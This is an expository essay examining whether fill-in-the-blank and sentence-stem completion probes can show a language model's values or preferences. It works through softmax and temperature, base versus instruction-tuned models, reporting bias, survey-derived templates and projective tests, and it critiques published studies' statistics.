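# Do Templated Completion Probes Reveal the Values or Preferences of Language Models?

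## What a templated completion probe is and what it is used to claim

In a templated completion probe, a researcher gives a language model (a program trained to predict text) a fixed sentence with a blank or an unfinished ending, and treats the most likely completion as a measurement. When the sentence is about what is good or what matters, as in "The most important thing in life is", some people take the completion as evidence of what the model values.

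Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Fill-Mask*, an undated teaching page that uses small and now old models, gives an example of such a probe, in which DistilBERT fills in the blank in "The goal of life is ___". The model gives "happiness" a probability of 3.6% and "survival" 3.1%, followed by "salvation", "freedom" and "unity" at between 1.5% and 1.7% each. These five words hold only 11.6% of the probability, and the rest is on words that the printout leaves out, so the printout is weak evidence that DistilBERT values happiness most and survival almost as much.

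The page also shows results for the same sentence from four other models. DistilRoBERTa also ranks "happiness" first. Bio_ClinicalBERT, which its developers adapted to hospital notes, ranks "comfort" first. For hateBERT, which its developers adapted to abusive online posts, the top two words are "death" and "suicide", and "cake" is fourth. The obvious explanation for hateBERT's results is the posts it was trained on, not a desire for death, and training text may explain "happiness" in the same way.

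Researchers still draw inferences of this kind, with more care. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) start with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They study reward models, which score answers by how much people are expected to like them. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same data. The prompt is a question rather than a sentence with a gap, but the researchers use the same logic as a completion probe. They rank the possible words and interpret the highest-ranked ones as a value.

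### From a text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and after the stem "The most important thing in life is" the scores were 2 for "love", 1 for "family" and 0 for "health". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and "love" is the modal continuation.

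To write more than one token, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. BERT-family models instead fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, but they also end in a softmax over the vocabulary.

A model's distribution over continuations is specific to the exact text it is given. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) states formally that changing the wording or order gives a different distribution, even when the model, the evidence and the question stay the same. The softmax therefore gives a separate distribution for each way of writing "what matters most in life?", not a single distribution over answers to the question itself.

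Temperature is a setting used when a program samples a token from the distribution. The program divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax. In the example above, T = 0.5 raises "love" to 86.7% and cuts "health" to 1.6%, while T = 2 lowers "love" to 50.6% and raises "health" to 18.6%. Temperature changes the gaps between the words' probabilities but not their order. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the program always takes the top token, so the output is the same whether that token led by a little or a lot.

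Estimating a model's answer from a few samples can miss less likely options. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will miss an option with a 10% probability 81% of the time. If one other option holds the remaining 90%, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the 10% to about 4.2%, so the chance of missing it in all five samples is 0.958⁵, or about 81%. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 59%.

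### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given the stem about the most important thing in life, it continues a document, which might be an essay, a greeting card or an insurance advertisement. Developers then usually turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow requests and answer as an assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. This model typically receives the same stem as a user's message and replies to it.

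Instruction-tuned models sometimes respond with a whole sentence or refuse sensitive questions, as Shen and colleagues note, so the first token may not be an answer. Formatting marks and sentence openings also compete with value words for probability. Christian and colleagues looked for the tokens that most distinguish the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the "greatest thing ever" question. The strongest token for Gemma was a pair of asterisks, which marks bold type, followed closely by "Love". For Llama, "Freedom" came first and "That" second.

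Further training does not wipe out the base model's leanings, and there is a mathematical reason to expect as much. In the idealised case that Christian and colleagues set out, training against a reward r turns the base model's distribution into

π_tuned(y|x) = (1/Z) · π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where x is the prompt, y the continuation, β a constant that sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. The base probability stays in the formula as a multiplier. If the base model gives "freedom" 20% and "love" 10%, the reward has to favour "love" by a factor of more than two before the order changes.

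Their measurements are consistent with this. They ranked 82 nouns by probability, some related to achievement and independence and others to relationships. When prompted for the greatest thing, Llama ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma did and the relationship words lower. The difference appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the two models.

### Where the method came from

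Templated completion probes began as a test of factual knowledge. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned stored facts into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. On a large set of facts from Wikidata, the biggest BERT model ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. The rate was 74.5% for one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", and 24.3% for relations where several answers could be correct. Questions about what matters in life also allow several answers.

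Petroni and colleagues warned that a model may produce the correct word only because it has learned which names occur together. They also warned that the choice of template changes the score. They argued that a fixed template therefore gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better-worded one might elicit facts that it missed.

That argument depends on there being a right answer. If one template yields "Florence" and another "Rome", we can check a biography of Dante to see which template worked better. Probes for values use the same procedure, but when the templates yield "happiness" and "family", there is nothing outside the model to check them against, so "lower bound" has no clear meaning.

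This shift came through research on social bias. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for", and scored how favorably the continuations portrayed each group. Openings about occupations drew more negative continuations for women than for men, while openings about respect drew more negative ones for men. The direction of the measured bias therefore depended on which type of opening the researchers used.

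Others then used such templates to study morals and values. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, turned survey items into sentences with a blank, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and compared the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant". *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) used templates for moral judgements in different countries, and got substantially worse results from a second template, "People in [Country] believe [Topic] is [Moral Judgment]". *EvalMORAAL* (2025) still uses this approach, comparing the probabilities of pairs such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable".

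### Value and preference as working terms

Arora and colleagues use the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as "core conceptions of the desirable within every individual and society". They distinguish values from morals, which involve judging conduct right or wrong. For a language model, a workable definition of a value is a lasting tendency, across many situations, to treat some kinds of outcome or conduct as better than others. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

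A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options. A stated preference is what a model says it would choose, and a revealed preference is one that a researcher infers from its choices. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues study revealed preferences by looking for the utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that best accounts for a model's choices across tasks. A value should show up as a pattern among preferences. Someone who values family, for example, will tend to choose a relative's graduation over a meeting, and a call home over a film.

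A completion probe ranks words as continuations of a sentence. "Love" can outrank "health" in that ranking without the model ever having been given a choice between the two, so inferring a value or preference from the ranking takes further argument.

### Four claims that one completion may have to support

Suppose a model continues "The most important thing in life is" with "love". People may use that result to support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

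1. Text like this tends to continue with "love".
2. The model answers "love" in this format.
3. The model is disposed to give this answer across formats.
4. This disposition guides what the model does.

Supporting the claim about text requires a base model and a check against actual writing. In an example from Google PAIR, a research group at Google, BERT ranks 1800, 1900 and 2000 among its top predictions when asked to fill in a year of birth. People are no more likely to be born at the turn of a century, but round numbers are more common in the books and Wikipedia articles that BERT learned from. An instruction-tuned model provides weaker evidence for this claim because its further training has moved it away from text in general.

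A claim about one format needs to be backed by the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature, and either the full distribution or enough samples to estimate it. The most likely continuation isn't enough by itself, because its probability may be low, as with DistilBERT's 3.6% for "happiness." Results within one format can still be very consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven recent models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility rankings to the choices. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. This is strong evidence that the models' pairwise choices are ordered, but it doesn't show what another format would give.

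A disposition across formats has to persist when the format of a question changes but its meaning does not. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 survey questions to five models of the GPT-4o generation. They reversed the order of the answer scale and varied whether the models replied with numbers or full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the survey. A report that such a model "answers like" one country rather than another might therefore have reflected the layout of the questionnaire. A claimed difference should be clearly larger than the differences that rewording alone produces.

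Some results meet that standard better. Christian and colleagues used 54 variations of their prompt, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. The contrast between Llama and Gemma reversed in the negative half, as it should if it reflects approval. A habit of using certain words more often would have made those words more likely in both halves. Still, all 54 prompts are variations on one question, and showing that two model families differ is weaker than showing that either holds a particular value.

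We can only learn whether a disposition guides action by watching what the model does when nobody is asking about its values. Shen and colleagues found that probed values correlate only weakly with how models rate concrete actions in everyday scenarios, and rating an action is not the same as taking it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences estimated from direct questions to predict play in the last round of strategic games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model secured for itself. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the orderly rankings it found and behaviour.

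Something like a preference can affect what models do. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. A separate test would be needed to show whether a completion probe would have detected this.

Running a probe, or judging a claim built on one, comes down to these steps:

- Choose the model, and decide whose preferences its continuations could express.
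- Write the template.
- Choose a readout, meaning the way to take an answer from the model, and score the continuations.
- Work out what the scores imply about strength of preference, if anything.
- Repeat the probe with other readouts, wordings and orders.
- Try it on models into which researchers have trained a known preference.
- Compare the result with questionnaires and forced choices.
- Check it against what the model does.
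- Look for the preference in the model's internal workings.

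## Deciding whose preferences a completion could express

A base model learns only to predict text that people have written, so its probabilities after "The most important thing in life is" estimate how often writers continue that phrase with each word. The estimate combines text from many writers, who may disagree.

### A mixture of writers

Take an invented example. Three equally large groups of people write sentences that begin with this stem. The first group finishes with "freedom" 60% of the time, the second with "faith" and the third with "money". In all three groups, the other 40% of the sentences end with "love". A base model that has learned this perfectly adds up the groups, each weighted by its share:

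p(word | stem) = Σ_g p(g | stem) · p(word | g, stem)

Suppose a model's completions reflect three equally weighted groups of writers. Each group writes "love" with probability 0.4 and its own word, "freedom", "faith" or "money", with probability 0.6. The model then gives "love" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other words 0.2. "Love" is the most likely completion, even though every group writes another word more often. Concluding that the model values love most would attribute to it a ranking that none of the groups hold.

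The same four numbers could also come from a population in which everybody writes "love" 40% of the time and each of the other words 20% of the time. "Love" would then be everyone's first choice. We can't distinguish these populations from one stem, but we might be able to from a longer text. Suppose the text already contains the answer "freedom", and the same writer then answers again independently. The probability of "freedom" rises to 0.6 if there are three groups, because this writer must belong to the first, but stays at 0.2 if everyone is alike.

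The stem's wording changes the groups' weights. "As our pastor used to remind us, the most important thing in life is" suggests a writer from the faith group. If the model gives that group a weight of 80%, "faith" gets 0.48, "love" still gets 0.4, and the other two words get 0.06 each. A group's favourite word overtakes "love" when the group supplies more than two-thirds of the writers, because 0.6 times the group's weight then exceeds 0.4.

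### What people bother to write down

People mostly write what seems worth saying, which often differs from what is typical. For example, hardly anyone writes that they breathed today. This is called reporting bias, and it is also why BERT favoured round birth years.

This especially affects sentences about what matters in life. They turn up in wedding speeches, obituaries and advertisements, where "money" would be awkward whatever the speaker cares about. Few people write that the most important thing in life is clean drinking water, although most would give up a lot to keep it. In the invented example, suppose that the faith group is no bigger than the others but writes such sentences five times as often. It then writes five out of every seven of them, and "faith", with a probability of 0.43, replaces "love", at 0.4, as the most likely continuation, even though people's values haven't changed.

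Cloze tests can measure how well a real model estimates people's completions, leaving values aside. In these tests, which psychologists have long used, a participant reads an unfinished sentence and supplies the next word. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared people's answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of base models trained on the same collection of text. They used 3,085 English stems with at least 100 human answers each. The best-matching model, which has 2.8 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.49, so its probabilities account for about a quarter of the variation in how often people gave each word.

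The largest errors were in the middle of the range, where the model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three out of four people gave. Jacobs and Grobol score only the first piece of each word, so the model's probability for "hive" can include other words that start with the same piece, "h". This can only raise the model's figure, so the true shortfall is probably larger. The model also sometimes ranked words differently from people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", people's most common ending was "hive", and the model's most likely ending was "swarm".

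The 2.8-billion-parameter model's rankings also followed counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia almost as closely as they followed people's answers. A completion could therefore rank high just because it forms a common phrase with the stem. Larger Pythia models matched people's answers better and followed these counts less closely, so a bigger base model may do better still. The stems come from research on language rather than values. Part of the gap between the model's rankings and people's answers may arise because the people who answered for psychologists are not the people who wrote the training text. Still, a correlation of 0.49 is a poor basis for treating one model's top word as most people's answer.

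### Who is speaking?

Even a perfect estimate of what writers say would not settle whether the model has any preference of its own. Three influential accounts of this question lead to different readings of the same completion.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The laws govern how objects behave without having any of the objects' goals, and a language model can likewise continue the words of honest or dishonest characters without having their goals. On this account, the completion "love" expresses a preference of whatever character the stem suggests, and a probe on a base model measures which characters the model predicts are likely to be speaking.

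A critic could reply, I think correctly, that these expectations are themselves a property of the model. The base versions of Llama and Gemma ranked value words differently after the same prompts, so something in the models must differ, perhaps because of their pretraining. But an expectation is not enough to show a preference, since a weather forecaster can expect rain without wanting it.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds take a related view of chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot that claims to have picked one may not have settled on anything. If the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. A completion is likewise one draw from the characters that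 still fit the text. We learn little from one "love" until we know how often the model produces it across repeated samples, and whether it still does so once the text has made clear who is talking.

The problem with this account is that a role can become permanent. If a model plays the same assistant in nearly every conversation and can send emails or spend money, the assistant's preferences have much the same effects as real ones would. Shanahan and colleagues accept that role-play can do real harm. Their account gives good reason not to infer feelings from a completion, but less reason not to use the completion to predict how the model will act.

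Later training plays a larger role in Anthropic's persona selection model (2026). Pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. If so, a completion can be evidence of what the Assistant says it values, provided that the Assistant is the one writing. The Assistant replies to a stem sent as a user's message, but the same stem sent as raw text, without the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's), may be continued in another voice.

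But training adjusts the whole network, so it may also change how the model continues text in which no assistant appears. If so, a raw-text completion from an instruction-tuned model would represent neither the original writers nor the Assistant. Anthropic leaves open how complete its account is, and answering that would require evidence from the internal activations of base models as well as from what models write.

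### What models write after an almost empty stem

If the stem suggests characters, an obvious experiment is to remove nearly everything from it. Kwon and Zou (2026) did this in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* with 36 short openings, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", along with some with only punctuation. They ran 16 models from four families without chat templates, collected 256,000 texts, and had one of the 16, GPT-OSS-120B, label each text by topic.

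The model families differed considerably in what they wrote about. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Literature made up 9.1% of Llama's texts, and psychology and philosophy were also common. DeepSeek models produced religious text 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the texts, including its own, which could have biased the counts. But the main pattern held when Kwon and Zou had two models from outside the four families relabel a sample.

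These subjects are not necessarily the models' favourites. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen produced exam questions because its training included many of them. The topics also changed with the style of the opening. Conversational openings led mostly to mathematics and programming, while openings like "This article presents," brought more medicine and biology. So even a two- or three-word opening that names no topic suggests a kind of document and a kind of writer.

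Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a blog post about the same work, describes the method as a glimpse of what a model learned before alignment. This overstates what the method shows, because all 16 models had been through later training, and removing the chat template from an instruction-tuned model doesn't turn it back into a base model. Traces of that training appear in the texts. When Qwen and GPT-OSS models got stuck repeating themselves, over a quarter of the repeated passages contained polite phrases such as "let me know".

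The template makes a large difference, however. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) studies the lack of variety in aligned models in terms of how concentrated their probabilities are. A model's most likely completion may therefore have a very high probability because of this general narrowing, rather than because the model is especially attached to that answer.

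Results differ when models are explicitly invited to write rather than given an empty stem. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) told 20 models to write about anything they wanted and collected 20 essays from each. The models tended towards the same abstract keywords, although the form of the writing varied from model to model. When the models were also given a computer and web access, the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life, ASCII art and NASA missions were among the most frequent topics. The persona account could explain why the essays converge, since a request brings out similar assistant personas. But the two studies used different models and ways of labelling text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

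### From the typical towards the ideal

There is more direct evidence that a model's answers mix what is common with what is good. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. The mean answers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25, so the first number was about 7% of the way from the average to the ideal. Across 36 such questions, the first number fell on the ideal side of the average 24 times, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.033).

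This result is weaker than it looks. Many of the "first numbers" were close to 3 whatever the question, such as 3.7 calories a day, 3.2 hours of sleep a night and 3.1 minutes late for an appointment. For most questions, the average was well above 3 and the ideal was below the average. Based on the averages and ideals Sivaprasad and colleagues list, a program that always answered "3" would fall on the ideal side of the average in 26 of the 36 cases, two more than GPT-4 did.

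Their second experiment avoids this problem. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and showed GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours, each with a grade, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave high hours the best grades, and another did the reverse. When asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4 gave 46.7 on average when more hours were better and 36.5 when fewer were better. It still reported the average accurately when asked for it, and the shift disappeared when the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random.

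So GPT-4's spontaneous answers shifted towards whatever the researchers' prompt presented as good. Because the value came from the prompt, the experiment doesn't show what GPT-4 itself treats as good. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), the final version of the paper, describes sampling as part descriptive and part prescriptive. This adds another ambiguity to a completion probe, because "love" may be what people usually write, what the text implies they ought to write, or something in between.

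GPT-4 is an instruction-tuned model, so its answers alone can't show how much of the pull came from later training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, address this by comparing 120 base models with instruction-tuned ("aligned") counterparts from the same developers. They used 10,050 decisions people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. For each decision, they gave the models the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities of the possible moves, such as "accept" and "reject". In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with what people did won.

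Base models won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. The instruction-tuned models did better when there was no history to react to, winning 57 to 14 on one-shot games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. They also won the first round of the bargaining games but lost heavily from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that later training moves a model towards behaviour people approve of and away from the bluffing and retaliation people actually engage in. A general loss of ability would not explain why the instruction-tuned models win the simpler games.

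When both models received the same plain text, the base models' lead shrank, but they still won about five to one. This supports the worry that later training changes more than the Assistant's own turns. The base models were better only by comparison, though, since no model's correlation with people's decisions reached 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation.

Shapira and colleagues explain the shift with the same reward formula that Christian and colleagues use. In the example of the invented writers, suppose that raters' approval doubles the weight of "love" and halves that of "money". The weights become 0.8 for "love", 0.2 each for "freedom" and "faith", and 0.1 for "money", which add up to 1.3. Dividing by that total, the model now gives "love" a probability of 61.5% and "money" only 7.7%, although a third of the writers still put money first.

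A base model is therefore usually the better choice for a claim about what people write or do, and the instruction-tuned model in its normal chat format is better for one about what an assistant will tell its users. But whether a base model gives a usable answer can depend heavily on how the prompt ends. When Shapira and colleagues ended their standard prompt with an unfinished piece of structured data, a field named "decision" followed by an open quotation mark, about 90% of the base models' probability went to valid moves. The share fell below 10% when the prompt ended in "Answer:" or just "I", and it was only slightly higher with "The decision is:", which looks much like the stem of a completion probe.

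A researcher who looks only at the valid answers can miss such a collapse. If "accept" has a probability of 6% and "reject" has 2%, rescaling them to add up to one gives "accept" a confident-looking 75%, even though 92% of the model's probability is on something else. Shapira and colleagues dropped every pair in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid moves. They could check this because their games had a fixed list of moves. "The most important thing in life is" has no such list, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which continuations count as answers.

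## Turning a question about values into a sentence with a blank

Researchers can decide beforehand which continuations count as answers by starting from a survey question, which comes with a list of permitted replies. They then rewrite the question as a stem, and each step of the rewriting can change what the question means.

### One survey question, step by step

Arora and colleagues took their stem about home life from Geert Hofstede's surveys of work-related values, in which people choose among several answers to show how important time for home life is to them.

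In the stem, the respondent has disappeared. The survey asks people about themselves, while "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" makes a general claim that belongs to nobody in particular. A researcher can put a subject back, but the choice of subject changes the question:

| Stem | What the completion describes |
|---|---|
| "Having enough time for home life is" | A general judgement by an unnamed writer |
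| "To me, having enough time for home life is" | The view of whoever is writing |
| "Most people think that having enough time for home life is" | The writer's beliefs about other people |
| "For you, having enough time for home life is" | Advice to a reader, or, in a chat, possibly the assistant itself |

What a writer values can differ from what the writer thinks most people value. For example, a writer who cares little about home life may know that most people care a lot. Using the word "I" doesn't make the sentence about the model. Some of Arora and colleagues' probes concern drug sales in "my neighbourhood" or whether "I or my family" have gone without cash income. A model has no neighbourhood or family, so its completions can only reflect what writers say about theirs.

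The researcher next chooses where to put the blank. In a sentence that begins "I ___ that one can be a good manager", the blank is the second word. A BERT-type model can fill it, but a model that writes from left to right would have to predict the word from "I" alone. For that kind of model, the researcher has to move the blank to the end or compare the probability of the whole sentence containing "agree" with that of the same sentence containing "disagree".

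The grammar of the blank also affects which answers fit. Few people write "unimportant" when they could write "not important", so comparing only the single words "important" and "unimportant" can miss most of the negative answers. Suppose that after "Having enough time for home life is" a model gives "important" 20%, "unimportant" 0.1% and "not" 10%. The ratio of "important" to "unimportant" is 200 to one. If half of the continuations that start with "not" go on to "important", the negative answers add up to 5.1%, and the ratio of positive to negative answers is about four to one. A BERT-type model with room for one token can't give "not important" at all.

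The framing of a stem can also affect the answer. "Missing time at home because of work is ___" covers the same concern as a stem about having time at home, but in negative terms. A model that simply favours positive words would approve of both, and only a pair of opposite stems would expose this. Small words can also slant a stem. In "Having the army rule is very ___", the word "very" prevents the answers "good" and "bad" from expressing a mild opinion.

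Finally, a few words have to replace the survey's degrees of importance. Arora and colleagues tried adding synonyms for each end of the scale, but these rarely fitted the sentence and in many languages were several words long. So each end has a single word, and one may be much more common than the other. In "There is ___ corruption in my country", the permitted answers are "abundant" and "no", and "no" is one of the most common words in English.

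### National surveys as blanks in thirteen languages

Arora and colleagues turned 24 of Hofstede's questions and 238 from the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries, into sentences with a blank. They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, each matched to one country, such as Greek to Greece and Urdu to Pakistan. Native speakers of six of the languages checked a tenth of the translations and gave them 4.73 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The study tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three multilingual models related to BERT that are now of historical interest.

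The score for each stem was

s = log P(w⁺) − log P(w⁻)

where w⁺ is the word for the high end of the survey's scale and w⁻ the word for the low end. If "important" has a probability of 6% and "unimportant" 2%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. Like the rescaled probabilities of "accept" and "reject", this score hides how much probability went to other words.

For each category of question, such as religion or migration, Arora and colleagues then checked whether countries that ranked high in the survey also ranked high in the model's scores. They found no statistically significant correlation in any category for any model. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one. But the 33 correlations for the World Values Survey range from −0.38 to 0.50 and average about 0.07, so there is little reason to think it did.

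The choice of pole made a large difference. On ethical values, mBERT's correlation with the survey was 0.04 using the score above, −0.24 using only the high word, and 0.63 using only the low word. The last correlation is significant on its own, but a researcher who runs 33 such tests should expect one or two significant results by chance. Someone who had tested only the low word on ethical values could have reported that mBERT reflects national ethics.

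To explain the poor match with surveys, Arora and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's editors don't represent their countries, and that people express themselves differently online than in surveys. Both are plausible, but unrepresentative editors can't explain why scores differ between two models trained on much the same text. mBERT and XLM each learned from Wikipedia in about a hundred languages, yet their scores on religious values correlated at only 0.09. Their scores correlated better on some topics, at 0.60 to 0.81 for political interest, so the stems were not producing pure noise. The poor match with surveys could come from the models, the training text or the stems, and the study's design can't separate these.

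### Following the same blanks through further training

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, used 237 of these probes to test whether training on new text changes a model's values. They recorded which of the two permitted words had the higher probability in three sizes of mT5, Google's multilingual model. Before any further training, the sizes agreed with one another on about 80% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. As in the earlier study, their answers matched the national surveys poorly.

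They then trained the smallest model on 2,000 sentences at a time, from Wikipedia, news articles, the Bible or the Quran. The Wikipedia and news sentences changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the language of the probe, and the religious texts changed between 9% and 43%. These figures alone don't show that the model's answers moved toward the views in the texts.

Other results count against that reading. Among the news sources, Reuters tended to change the most answers, even though it is politically neutral. Within each probe language, the answers to mostly the same questions changed regardless of the new text's language, and only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. Choenni and colleagues conclude that the content of the new text may not be the main reason for the shifts.

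A simpler explanation is that some answers were close to a tie. If "important" leads "unimportant" by 51 to 49, almost any further training can reverse the order, whereas a lead of 95 to 5 will usually hold. Counting reversals can therefore make a small shift in probability look like a change in values. Content may still play some part, since the sources' effects differed most from each other on questions about religion. A follow-up of this kind needs to report how far the probabilities moved and compare that shift with the one produced by training on morally neutral text.

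### Stems borrowed from psychology

Other researchers leave the ending open and take their stems from sentence completion tests. In the best-known of these, which the psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1950, a person completes 40 stems such as "I like" and "My greatest fear". A scorer rates each completion from 0 to 6, with 3 for neutral answers and high scores for signs of conflict. The total score is meant to measure how well adjusted the person is. It doesn't rank the person's values, so a researcher who uses the stems for that purpose has to validate them again.

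Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, adapted Rotter's stems for more than 30 language models. They first asked the models to list their values, and sorted the resulting words into three groups that they named Competence, Character and Integrity. They then wrote 50 stems to bring out these values and had GPT-4 score the completions, with 6 for agreement with a value, 3 for neutral and 0 for conflict. GPT-4's marks agreed well with those of human scorers, at a weighted kappa of 0.8. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

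That figure shows that GPT-4 and people score completions similarly. It doesn't show that a completion reveals a value, and Biedma and colleagues don't test the scores against behaviour. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so it scored its own completions as well as the other models'.

Another problem is that several stems, including "Other LLMs", "Misinformation" and "My data", indicate that the speaker is an AI. An assistant trained to describe itself as accurate and fair will probably do so when completing them, just as it did when asked to list its values. If the completions match the list, that may only show that the assistant described itself the same way twice.

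Base models scored close to neutral, which Biedma and colleagues interpret as having no significant value orientation. But in their example, the base model Llama 2 continued "I" with a question about upgrading computer memory. Irrelevant text like this would score a neutral 3, and so would a mixture of writers whose strong opinions cancel out. The instruction-tuned Tulu 2 continued the same stem by saying that it likes to spend its free time reading books. This answer is more value-laden, but it can't be true of Tulu 2, which has no free time.

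Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, turned the 60 items of a standard personality questionnaire into sentences with a blank. "I often take the lead" became "I ___ take the lead", with five permitted answers from "never" to "always". Since the model is given the options, this is closer to a multiple-choice question than to an open completion. Some items also became hard to read. For example, to report a good imagination, a respondent has to answer that they are "never" a person who lacks imagination.

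Sixty people completed the blanks twice, two weeks apart, and their scores on the five traits correlated at 0.77 to 0.90, about as well as on the original questionnaire. Four models completed them 100 times each. Each trait is scored from 12 to 60, and the variance of a model's scores ranged from 0.97 for DeepSeek on agreeableness to 12.06 for Llama 3.1 8B on conscientiousness. The researchers conclude that the models are much less stable than people.

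The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two statistics measure different things. A correlation across 60 people shows whether they keep the same rank order when retested. If everyone scored exactly five points higher the second time, the correlation would still be perfect. A variance shows how far one model's scores spread around their average. Llama's variance of 12.06 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on a scale with a range of 48, which isn't obviously more than a person's scores would vary over 100 attempts.

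The better evidence of instability is the rise in Llama's average conscientiousness score, from 35.5 on the original questionnaire to 45.8 on the blanks, about three times that standard deviation. Even this rise can't be compared directly with the human figures, because the statistic used for people's agreement across wordings leaves out any shift that everyone shares.

In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) borrow the most from clinical psychology. They combine new sentence stems with inkblots and ambiguous pictures, reasoning that a model may have memorised published questionnaires and learned to give respectable answers to them. Such tests are called projective because people are supposed to project their concerns onto vague material. Psychologists have long disputed whether people do this and whether scorers simply find what they expect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge the debate.

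Projective tests are also harder to justify for language models than for people. Such a test is meant to reveal concerns that a person can't or won't report. A language model will complete any stem because it was trained to, so a fluent, emotional completion isn't evidence that the model has such concerns.

GenPT avoids part of this problem by giving the models characters to play, so that there is a right answer to recover. Some were anime characters with known personality ratings, and others were clients from counselling dialogues with known levels of depression and suicide risk. A second model scored the responses, and a diagnosis step turned the scores into a verdict. The questionnaires did better than GenPT on personality. On depression, which has four levels, the questionnaires identified the correct level for 2 of the 15 characters, while GenPT did so for 3, 6 and 6, depending on which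 model scored the responses. On suicide risk, the questionnaires were correct for 3 characters, and GenPT for 6, 4 and 1.

Guessing at random among four levels would get about four right out of 15, so these results only weakly support either method. They also pool the sentence stems with the pictures and inkblots, so there is no separate figure for sentence completion. And recovering an assigned character is different from finding a preference the model has without an assigned role.

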